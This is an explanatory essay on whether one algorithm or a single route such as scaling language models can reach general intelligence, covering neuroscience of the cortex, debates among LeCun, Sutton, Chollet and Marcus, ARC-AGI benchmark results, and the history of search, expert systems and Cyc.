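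Real data do not satisfy this assumption, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. When every dataset is equally likely, almost all datasets are random noise. At most about one random string in 500,000 can be compressed by even 20 bits, whereas real datasets can be compressed a great deal.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns, even in kinds of data they weren't designed for. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave these to convolutional networks, which normally process pictures. The networks fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, and even untrained language models had the same bias.

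This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every problem needs its own learner. Solomonoff induction is also consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because it assumes from the start that simple patterns are more likely. But the experiments do not favour any one design, because convolutional networks and language models both had this useful bias.

### One algorithm in the cortex

The claim that a single algorithm produces intelligence relies heavily on evidence from the brain. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex consists of small columns of cells that all perform the same computation. *The life of the cortical column* quotes him as writing that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". On this view, the visual and auditory areas do different jobs only because they receive different inputs. Part of his evidence was that anatomists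 counted about 110 neurons in a narrow cylinder of tissue wherever they sampled the cortex.

If Mountcastle was right, the auditory cortex should be able to process vision when it receives signals from the eyes. The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested this with the rewired ferrets. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery, in which the researchers damaged a normal target of the nerve fibres from the eyes in newborn animals and cut the fibres that carry signals about sound to the brain's relay station for hearing. Fibres from the eyes then grew into that relay, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex.

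Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles. Cells that responded most strongly to the same angle formed clusters, as they do in the visual cortex, although the overall map was less orderly.

Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) ran the behavioural test in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*. They rewired only one side of each ferret's brain and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, using lights that the normal side processed. Then they showed lights to the rewired side, and the ferrets responded to them as lights. Destroying the ordinary visual relay on that side did not stop the ferrets from doing this, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex did.

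Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company that made the Palm Pilot, built a theory of intelligence on Mountcastle's proposal. In *On Intelligence* (2004) he argued that every part of the cortex stores patterns and uses them to predict what comes next. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos cited the ferrets in *The Master Algorithm* (2015), where he proposed that a single algorithm could learn all knowledge from data. (Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" also favours general methods, but does not require that there be only one.)

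Domingos describes five schools of machine learning, whose methods are inferring rules, adjusting neural networks, evolving programs, calculating probabilities and comparing new cases with old ones. He thinks no existing method is the master algorithm, and he expects the master algorithm to unify all five. But an algorithm that joins five methods could just as well be called a hybrid design.

The neuroscience has also become less favourable to a uniform cortex:

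- **Cell counts.** The primary visual cortex of primates has about 270 neurons per cylinder. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reports that more recent work has not supported uniformity across the cortex.
- **Boundaries.** It is hard to say where one column ends and the next begins. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* describes measurements in which 90% of synapses, the connections between neurons, were with cells more than 100 micrometres outside the column.
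- **Different computations.** *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* defends a common circuit, but only for the sensory areas, because there is good evidence that the frontal cortex computes differently.
- **Development.** The cortex does begin as a sheet with common features, but *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* explains that genes and chemical signals then mark out its regions. Neural activity only partly directs what forms inside them.

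The ferrets' behaviour also has a simpler explanation. *Against cortical reorganisation* points out that the animals only had to detect a light, which the auditory cortex could do with the general signal detection it already performs. The test did not require the line-detecting cells.

The experiments support a modest version of Mountcastle's idea, in which sensory areas share much of their machinery and their inputs help shape it. Even if the cortex were completely uniform, that would not account for the rest of the brain, such as the hippocampus, which we need to form new memories. And if one algorithm did produce all human intelligence, it would be sufficient for intelligence, but others might be too.

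Allen Newell conceived the well-known Soar system as an attempt to build a mind on a single principle, but under John Laird it came to use several, as Florka recounts in *Competing Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Florka takes this as evidence that single-principle systems run into practical limits. One program's history is weak support for that, particularly since language models have acquired many abilities from the single task of predicting text.

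### One missing idea

Many proposals for AGI assume that only one ingredient is missing. *Four Paths to AI* (Connell and Livingston, 2007) calls these proposals "silver bullets". Its examples include richer logic, reasoning with degrees of truth, a deep understanding of language, a physical body and quantum computing. Yann LeCun's later proposal that AI needs a world model is similar.

Connell and Livingston warn that someone who proposes a single principle may have picked the wrong gap to fill. A system may also have several gaps, and filling one may only reveal the next. Fluent language, for instance, did not give GPT-5 a long-term memory.

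In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, the physicist David Deutsch argued that AGI must be possible because a universal computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he thought that people are distinguished by their ability to create new explanations, and that nobody knows how they do it. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people guess at explanations and then criticise them, rather than deriving them from repeated observations. He concluded that AGI must wait until philosophers can explain how this creativity works. He thought it plausible that only a single idea was missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

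Deutsch's example is the calendar. He had seen thousands of dates that began with "19", yet he fully expected the year after 1999 to begin with "20", because he understood how calendars work. This is a good objection to a learner that only expects more of the same, but it does not refute Solomonoff induction, which would give a high weight to a short program that counts upwards and so predicts 2000.

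His question about creativity is harder to answer. Solomonoff induction doesn't need to invent explanations because it starts with every possible program, which also makes it impossible to run. A feasible system has to come up with a few good candidates without trying every program.

Goertzel replied the same year, in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He agreed that AGI is possible but denied that a philosophical breakthrough was the main thing missing. He attributed the lack of AGI to weak hardware, scarce funding and the difficulty of getting different components to work together. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) still treats cooperation between different learning processes as essential when resources are limited.

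Events since 2012 favour Goertzel on hardware and money. Language models improved enormously as both increased, and their builders did not begin with a theory of explanation. Deutsch could still be right if these models stop short of AGI because they cannot create the kind of explanations he means. Goertzel's third obstacle, however, has not held back the leading route in the way he expected, since a language model is mostly one large network.

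### Many approximations of one principle

Engineers can approximate Solomonoff induction in many ways. Lempel-Ziv, a method for compressing files, predicts data from sequences that have already occurred. Context Tree Weighting averages over many models that use different amounts of recent history. The Speed Prior penalises programs that take a long time to run. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a small approximation of AIXI that used random samples to estimate how well its plans would turn out, and it learned simple games such as noughts and crosses.

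Neural networks can learn to approximate the principle too. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several designs on sequences from randomly generated sources. For one family of sources, Context Tree Weighting is the best possible predictor, so they compared each network with it. Large transformers matched it, as did large LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. When the sequences were four times as long as in training, the LSTMs still predicted well but the transformers did not.

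*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) offers the hypothesis that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method, and discusses evidence for and against it. Even if the hypothesis is true, a better approximation may still appear.

Approximations that are equally good on average can also fail in different environments. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, imagine a predictor that copies the ideal one except after a certain rare opening, when it guesses at random for a long time. Its average score barely drops because the opening is so rare, but it does very badly in an environment that always begins that way. If the average loss is one bit worse than ideal, the total error in an environment of 20-bit complexity can be on the order of a million, compared with about 20 for the ideal predictor.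 These results support adding rare but important tasks to the training data, which reduces the possible damage without changing the design.

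## Whether language models are a sufficient route

Language models are one of many ways to approximate a good predictor, but they have attracted far more money than any other. Researchers disagree on whether this route is sufficient, that is, whether developers could reach AGI by enlarging these models and improving their training, without a fundamentally new approach. Other routes may also work even if this one is sufficient. If it isn't, the leading companies will run out of money, data or chips before they reach AGI.

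### The case for scaling

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for general methods in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. AI researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helped at first, but then the program stopped improving. As computers became cheaper, simpler methods that could use more computation overtook it. The news site Transformer gives an example of the weakness of built-in knowledge in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In the 1970s, the builders of a diagnostic program asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of rules, which left out any expertise the doctors could not put into words.

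The scaling hypothesis is that the same kind of network, trained with enough compute and data, will become generally intelligent. This goes further than Sutton's essay, and Sutton himself rejects language models as the route to AGI. He objects that they learn to imitate what people have written, and he wants machines to learn from their own experience. He regards human text as another form of built-in human knowledge.

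*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, sets out the case that supporters of scaling make. They argue that the power law between compute and loss has held while compute grew by several orders of magnitude, and that there is no principled reason to expect it to fail at any particular scale. In their view, the models' wide range of abilities suggests that they are learning something general, and developers can address the remaining gaps with tools, better training and data that the models generate themselves.

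This argument combines three claims:

- Loss will keep falling as compute grows.
- Lower loss will keep bringing new abilities.
- Those abilities will add up to AGI.

Measurements of loss directly support only the first claim. Separate evidence for the second comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI agents fail at it more than half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and possibly faster towards the end. No measurement yet supports the third claim, because nobody knows how long the list of abilities has to be.

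Nobody has observed a ceiling, and the near-zero scores on some tasks that sceptics often cite can hide steady improvement. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores about 3% (0.5^5), and if it improves to 90% per digit, it scores 59%. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden jump. Sarma and colleagues cite research on language models in which abilities that seemed to appear suddenly turned out to improve smoothly once the researchers scored probabilities instead of counting fully correct answers.

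Data may run short before compute does. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Models can produce more training data, most easily where a program can check the result. For example, a developer can have a model attempt a million programming problems, keep the solutions that pass the tests and train on those. This is harder to do with business plans, because no program can test whether a plan is good.

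### World models

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, said before he left, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He thinks language models lack a connection to the senses, the ability to plan, and a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including because of the system's own actions.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Suppose a camera films a car approaching a junction beside a tree. A system that predicts the next frame pixel by pixel must predict every leaf, although nobody can know how the leaves will move. JEPA avoids this by predicting a summary of the scene:

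1. An encoder turns the current frames into a list of numbers that describes the scene.
2. Another encoder does the same for the later frames.
3. A predictor tries to work out the later list from the current one.
4. Training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the actual one.

Training compares the lists, not the pixels, so the encoders can leave out the leaves and keep the car. But they could also produce the same list for every scene, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless, so designers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

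If the predictor also takes an action as input, the system can plan by predicting the results of several possible actions and picking the one that leads closest to its goal. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2, a version of this design, moved unfamiliar objects on command, which is evidence that the learned summaries carry over to new objects. But according to Transformer, planning with world models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks, so the robot result is little evidence about whether the method could plan a week of work.

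LeCun now runs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), a Paris startup that aims to build world models general enough to simulate cause and effect both within and beyond the physical world. Other researchers have also turned to world models, but they do not all mean the same thing by the term. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, distinguishes three types: renderers, which produce realistic-looking scenes; simulators, which reproduce the physical structure of a world; and planners, which predict what an agent should do (O'Brien, 2026, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*). In June 2026 Li considered renderers the most commercially viable. LeCun's argument requires planners, so good sales of renderers would not support it.

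### Learning from experience

Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, think language models are insufficient because they lack experience. A language model learns mostly from records of what people have done, and its developers fix the strengths of its connections before releasing it. Sutton and Silver want agents that act, observe what happens and keep learning for as long as they run.

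One way to do this is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s. The agent keeps an estimate, V(s), of the total reward it can expect from each situation s. After every step it corrects the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent expected a total reward of 10, received nothing on this step, and expects 6 from its new situation. Its estimate was 4 too high, so with α = 0.5 it lowers the estimate from 10 to 8. The agent can therefore learn from each move without waiting for the end of the game. The brain's dopamine system appears to use the same algorithm.

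The best evidence for this approach comes from games. AlphaGo Zero, a later program from Silver's team, became stronger than AlphaGo by playing against itself, without studying human games. But a computer can play millions of games of Go quickly, and the rules determine who has won. In most of life, practice is slower and success is harder to define.

Systems that learn from experience don't necessarily learn quickly either. One of Transformer's writers, who grew up in Florida, had to log 50 hours of supervised driving to get a licence. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 100,000 times as much practice on real roads. The comparison is rough, because a teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move.

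Language-model developers now use reinforcement learning too, so the two sides' positions are closer than they seem. They still disagree on whether human text is a good starting point and whether a system can stop learning once it is released.

### Programs and symbols

François Chollet has called large language models a dead end for AGI, as Afifi-Sabet recounts in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He also thinks they have drawn money away from better ideas. His alternative is program search. Given a few examples of a task, the system looks for a short program that turns each input into the right output, then runs it on a new input. If every example shows a shape sliding to the right edge of a grid, the program might be "move the shape right until it meets the edge". The method needs only a few examples, and a person can read the program it finds. However, the number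 of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so Chollet wants neural networks to suggest which ones to try.

Search without neural networks has had some success on Chollet's puzzles. In 2020 the winner of the first contest solved about 20% of them by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that their purely symbolic program solved 13.33% of the public tasks in a harder second set, using 30 seconds of processor time for each. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24%, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. They conclude that the combination is better than either part, and they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

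The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also favours a combination, known as neurosymbolic AI, in which neural networks handle messy data such as images, while explicit symbols and rules keep track of facts. A symbolic record that a key is in a box stays the same until something moves the key, whereas a network that only predicts likely text might lose track of it. Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models.

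### The record on ARC

Chollet's puzzles are an unusually good test of these predictions because a critic of language models designed them. Each task in the first set, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) uses the same format but requires more reasoning steps. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task.

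ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, so players must discover how each game works and what counts as winning (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, scores players by how few actions they need, and thinking between actions does not lower the score. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people do gets 25% of the credit, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026).

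Late in 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later managed only 0.43%, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports. Scores then rose very quickly, as ARC Prize's *Results* and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* record:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
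|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's highest score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. It still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". Much of its difficulty with the Standard harness therefore seems to have been keeping track of earlier work.

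Critics say the higher score depends on software that rival developers can't use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That is a good reason to compare companies by the Standard score, but the higher score matters more for judging the route, which includes the software around the model. Chollet made a similar distinction in July, after OpenAI reported that two general settings had tripled GPT-5.6's score. He said that a harness built for the benchmark was off limits but general settings open to all of a company's customers were fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The November score of 100% is safer to compare with Astra's 99.9% than with its 62.7%.

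Training on similar tasks may account for some of the progress. While checking Google's Gemini 3, the foundation gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or its colours, yet the model's reasoning used ARC's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The foundation believes developers trained their models on many ARC-like tasks, deliberately or not. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 also did not carry over to the games in ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

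The games should be harder to practise for because the foundation designed each one to differ from the others and from existing video games. Developers could still study the 25 public games, so practice may have helped there too.

Even so, the ARC-AGI-3 results weakened the sceptics' case. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they solved. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet had also said in advance that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. Language models met that standard within six months.

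### Whether the prediction failed or the route changed

Chollet can reply that he had criticised a different kind of system from the ones that succeeded. From 2019 to 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text, and those models did badly on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. The foundation reports that in March 2026 even the newest models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without this reasoning.

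The prediction that more text and larger networks would not be enough has therefore held up on this test, but the prediction that the whole language-model route was a dead end has held up much less well. Developers added reinforcement learning and tools, which are part of that route as defined at the start, and kept the large networks underneath.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also claimed some credit, calling it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models. While playing games, Astra wrote itself notes in a compact code that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. When ARC Prize tested it in a setup that let it run programs, it wrote maze solvers and other tools for particular games. Marcus is right that explicit symbols were useful. But Astra devised this notation itself, so its success does not show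 that researchers must design the symbolic part, or that they need a different route to get one.

These disputes are hard to settle because the claims are vague. If a sceptic doesn't name the design, they can credit any success to a new design, and a supporter can call any addition a form of scaling. If the sceptic doesn't name the task, they can always point to another unsolved one. A better claim would be: "A transformer trained only to predict text, with no extra reasoning or tools, will score below 50% on new ARC-AGI-1 tasks, whatever its size." Anyone could test that claim at each new size, and one success would refute it.

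Broader claims are much harder to test. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) argues that deep neural networks are "poor candidates" for AGI because of their many limitations. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues that current neural networks cannot produce AGI "regardless of scale". Neither abstract names a task that such networks will always fail, so perhaps only an AGI built from such networks could disprove either claim.

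The scaling hypothesis has the same problem in reverse, because after any failure its supporters can ask for a larger model. To test both sides, Sarma and colleagues propose checking whether training runs that cost $10 billion or more produce models that are better at unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long, multi-step tasks. If performance on these stalled despite the extra compute, the case for a new design would be stronger. They admit that nobody yet knows how to design tests that reliably separate real generalisation from clever use of familiar patterns.

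Vague definitions also let people declare success too early. When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Marcus replied with a ten-point definition and said Astra met only one or two of the points. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI either. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real-world situations lack.

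### What language models still do badly

Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. METR's measure of task length requires success only half the time, so an agent can score well on it and still be too unreliable to work alone.

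Marcus considers the robustness of Astra's world models the key open question. He expects Astra to do best in areas where a computer can verify the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation saw the same limit in earlier models, which could automate work if they already knew the field well and had an exact way to check results. People, by contrast, can reason about a new game or an unfamiliar machine without years of background. The foundation wrote this before Astra, whose success in unfamiliar games weakens the claim that models need prior knowledge of a field. That success does little to weaken the claim that they need exact checks, because games also show when a level is complete.

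Learning after deployment is another weakness, as GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory showed. Notes are a partial substitute. Astra's notes let it use what it had learned earlier in a game, but they do not change the network. Relying on notes can work for a while, but the notes get longer and some skills are hard to write down.

How efficiently language models learn depends on whether one counts their earlier training. In an ARC game, Astra learns from fewer actions than most people need. But it has already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and ARC Prize's score leaves out this training. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for prior knowledge, so needing few actions does not by itself show that Astra learns as efficiently as a person.

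Open-ended research has no fixed goal and often no quick way to check an answer. An agent may be able to run experiments before it can judge which results are valuable. In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that machines were still far from producing innovations that change a whole field. After Astra's success in September, the foundation was still exploring how to test for open-ended innovation.

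### What experts expect

Sarma and colleagues divide expert opinion on AGI into three camps. Scaling maximalists, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expect larger versions of current designs and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the early 2030s. Advocates of a paradigm shift think deep learning is a sound foundation but needs something more, which could be a modest improvement or a radical change. They include LeCun and, at the sceptical end, Marcus. Economic skeptics doubt that AGI would transform the economy quickly, so they may agree with either of the other camps about how to build it. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND report, and human researchers checked and revised it.)

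The middle camp is broad, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is. It includes people who expect one better training method and people who expect to replace most of the current design. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that the field is now back in an "age of research", only "with big computers". He is asking for new ideas as well as large-scale computing.

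Large surveys do not settle whether language models are sufficient, because their main questions are about when AI will reach some level, not how. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour, a similar-sounding milestone, was 2116. A respondent who gives an early date may expect language models to succeed or may expect researchers to find a replacement soon.

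## Designs defeated by search and by hand-entered knowledge

Experts had high hopes for earlier routes too. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Many programs of that period used correct methods, in that they would find an answer if they ran for long enough. But as problems got larger, the computation they needed grew faster than the computing power anyone could supply.

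### Combinatorial explosion

A combinatorial explosion is exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as a problem gets larger. If a program has ten options at every step, five steps give 10^5 possible sequences. A computer that checks a billion sequences a second can search these almost instantly. Twenty steps give 10^20 sequences, which would take the same computer about 3,000 years.

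Faster hardware extends the search only slightly. A computer a thousand times faster would finish the 20-step problem in about three years, but a 23-step problem would still take 3,000 years. In general, b options at each of d steps give b^d sequences, so a computer that is k times faster can look only log k / log b steps further in the same time. With ten options, each tenfold increase in speed adds one step.

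Automatic theorem provers ran into this problem early. Logicians had shown that a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any statement that follows from a set of axioms, and in the 1950s researchers hoped to run such searches on computers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote that the combinatorial explosion had quickly cancelled out the gains from faster machines. Like AIXItl, but on a smaller scale, the provers were workable in principle but not feasible in practice.

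Herbert Simon and Allen Newell designed the General Problem Solver to solve any problem by breaking it into smaller ones. According to John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, they published predictions of what computers would achieve by certain dates, and the predictions failed. McCarthy, another founder of the field, still thought someone would probably invent an adequate general scheme eventually.

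SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his PhD at MIT, was the most admired demonstration of the period. It conversed in English about blocks on a simulated table, carrying out commands, asking about ambiguous ones and answering questions about earlier events. The command "put the pyramid on the block in the box" is ambiguous because it could refer to a pyramid that is on a block or to a block that is in the box. A program with a complete record of the table can check which of these exists.

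Such checks are easy only in a very small world. Three blocks can be arranged in stacks in 13 ways, ten blocks in about 59 million and twenty in about 3 × 10^20, even if the stacks' positions on the table don't matter. A method that had to examine every arrangement would soon become useless as blocks were added, though SHRDLU did not have to do so. Lighthill reported that a large computer could barely handle a slow conversation about the blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the same methods from covering a much wider range of subjects.

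### Lighthill and his critics

Lighthill wrote his report for the Science Research Council, which funded university research in Britain. He approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but not of the basic research between the two, which he called "building robots". He singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of AI's disappointments.

Lighthill also argued that programs escaped the combinatorial explosion only when people gave them detailed knowledge of the problem. The best chess programs of the time played like a good English club player. They looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula people had worked out from experience. He concluded that the intelligence was human and the computer contributed only speed. The report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade.

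The council published several replies with it. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland pointed out that AI researchers had known about the explosion for years and had responded by developing heuristics, which are rules of thumb for where a program should look first. The computer scientist Roger Needham, who mostly agreed with Lighthill, gave the example of looking for a letter from the council in the file marked with the council's name. The letter may be elsewhere, but the rule usually avoids a search of the whole office.

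McCarthy made the same point as Sutherland and added evidence from chess. Programs usually made mistakes because they had failed to examine the right line of play, less often because they had misjudged the final position. Choosing what to search therefore mattered more than the scoring formula that Lighthill had emphasised.

These replies show that the problem Lighthill raised was already known, but they leave open whether heuristics would be enough to solve it. Sutherland admitted that nobody could yet know how far heuristics would extend. He also said that no way of making a program create its own heuristics was in sight.

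### How a cost barrier can fall

Alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut for two-player games that researchers were already using in 1973, saves work without any risk of missing the answer. Once a program finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative, it can skip the other replies to that move. If it tries the best moves first, a search of 10^20 sequences shrinks to about 2 × 10^10, and 3,000 years become 20 seconds. The saving is much smaller if it tries bad moves first, so the method still depends on good guesses about which moves are best.

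AlphaGo's neural networks learned to make such guesses, so the program had fewer options to consider at each step and did not have to play every line to the end. If learned guidance cuts ten options to two, 20 steps give only 2^20 sequences, or about a million. But the guidance may discard the right option. If there is a 5% chance of this at each step, the right sequence has only a 36% chance of surviving all 20. AlphaGo reduced this risk by spending less time on unpromising moves instead of ruling them out.

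AlphaGo Zero then learned to guide its search without human games, which answers Lighthill's complaint that the intelligence in such programs came from people. Both AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero still used search. Training made that search feasible by guiding it better, although the training itself took a great deal of computation.

Lighthill's list of disappointments also shows how hard it is to tell which barriers will last. He thought computer recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach and commercially useful machine translation was unlikely. Ordinary software now does both, largely because programs learned from examples. But he also reported that people who had studied the work generally thought highly general learning systems would not arrive in the 20th century, and they were right.

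### Repeating evolution

Artificial evolution is also a search. A computer makes many varied copies of a program, keeps the ones that do best and repeats the process. There are far too many possible programs to try them all, but natural evolution had the same problem with genes and still succeeded.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom judged that repeating the whole of evolution by brute force was far out of reach, although a more directed search might need much less compute. Any such estimate is very uncertain because it multiplies several poorly known quantities, including the number of nervous systems to simulate, the length of time and the amount of detail. If each of these three could plausibly vary by a factor of a thousand, the total could vary by a factor of a billion. Even if today's compute matched the lowest estimate, it would take 15 years to reach the highest at the fourfold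 yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues report for the largest training runs. If growth stopped, compute might never reach the amount required.

Engineers could save effort by selecting directly for intelligence, which natural evolution did not do, and by not having to wait for animals to grow up and breed. But they might have to simulate a rich environment, which could take more computation than simulating the animals' brains.

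The fact that evolution produced intelligence once also doesn't show that it would probably do so again. Even if intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion, anyone who asks how likely that is must live on a planet where it did. Even a computer that could repeat the whole history of life might therefore have to do so many times before intelligence evolved.

### Expert systems

Another way to avoid a huge search is to ask people who already know where to look. Dendral, a Stanford program from the 1960s, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), show how each kind of chemical knowledge reduced the possible structures for a molecule with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom:

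| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading magnetic resonance data | 1 |

The last and most specialised set of rules did most of the narrowing, cutting more than a million candidates to one. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power comes mainly from specific knowledge, and that little of this knowledge can be made general without losing most of its power.

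Dendral's success led to expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competent performance on many useful tasks. When a system made a mistake, an expert corrected it by adding or changing rules. By 1987 people had built thousands of these systems in fields from geology to finance.

Each new field needed its own rules. If one field takes 1,000 rules and few carry over, ten fields take nearly 10,000. This growth is much slower than a combinatorial explosion, but experts' time, unlike computing, does not keep getting cheaper. A route that needs new human labour for every new ability can therefore stay expensive even as hardware improves.

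Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they failed badly just outside their field. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program diagnosing a rusty old car with measles. Someone could add a rule that cars don't catch diseases, but the program might then make the same mistake about a boat. People avoid such errors because they can fall back on vast general knowledge.

### Cyc

In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to give a computer the general knowledge that every adult takes for granted. It employed people to write this knowledge down as facts and rules. Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

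Lenat expected people to enter only some of the knowledge. His earlier learning programs had made promising discoveries and then stopped producing new ones, which Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, blamed on how little they knew. We learn most easily at the edge of what we already know, so a program that knows very little learns slowly. He proposed to "prime the pump" by entering tens of millions of pieces of common knowledge by hand, after which he expected the program to learn mostly by reading.

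Reading requires a lot of unstated knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum's example is "Napoleon died on St Helena. Wellington was saddened." We understand that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death only because we know that dead people don't feel sad and that people react to news.

Lenat also had some evidence that the work was getting easier as Cyc grew, because its staff could describe new facts with concepts they had already entered. In 1989 Cyc had about half a million entries, and he expected a hundred times as many by the end of 1994. He thought that at about that size, letting Cyc learn would take less effort than entering facts by hand. He jokingly named 1 September 1994 as the date when machines would learn.

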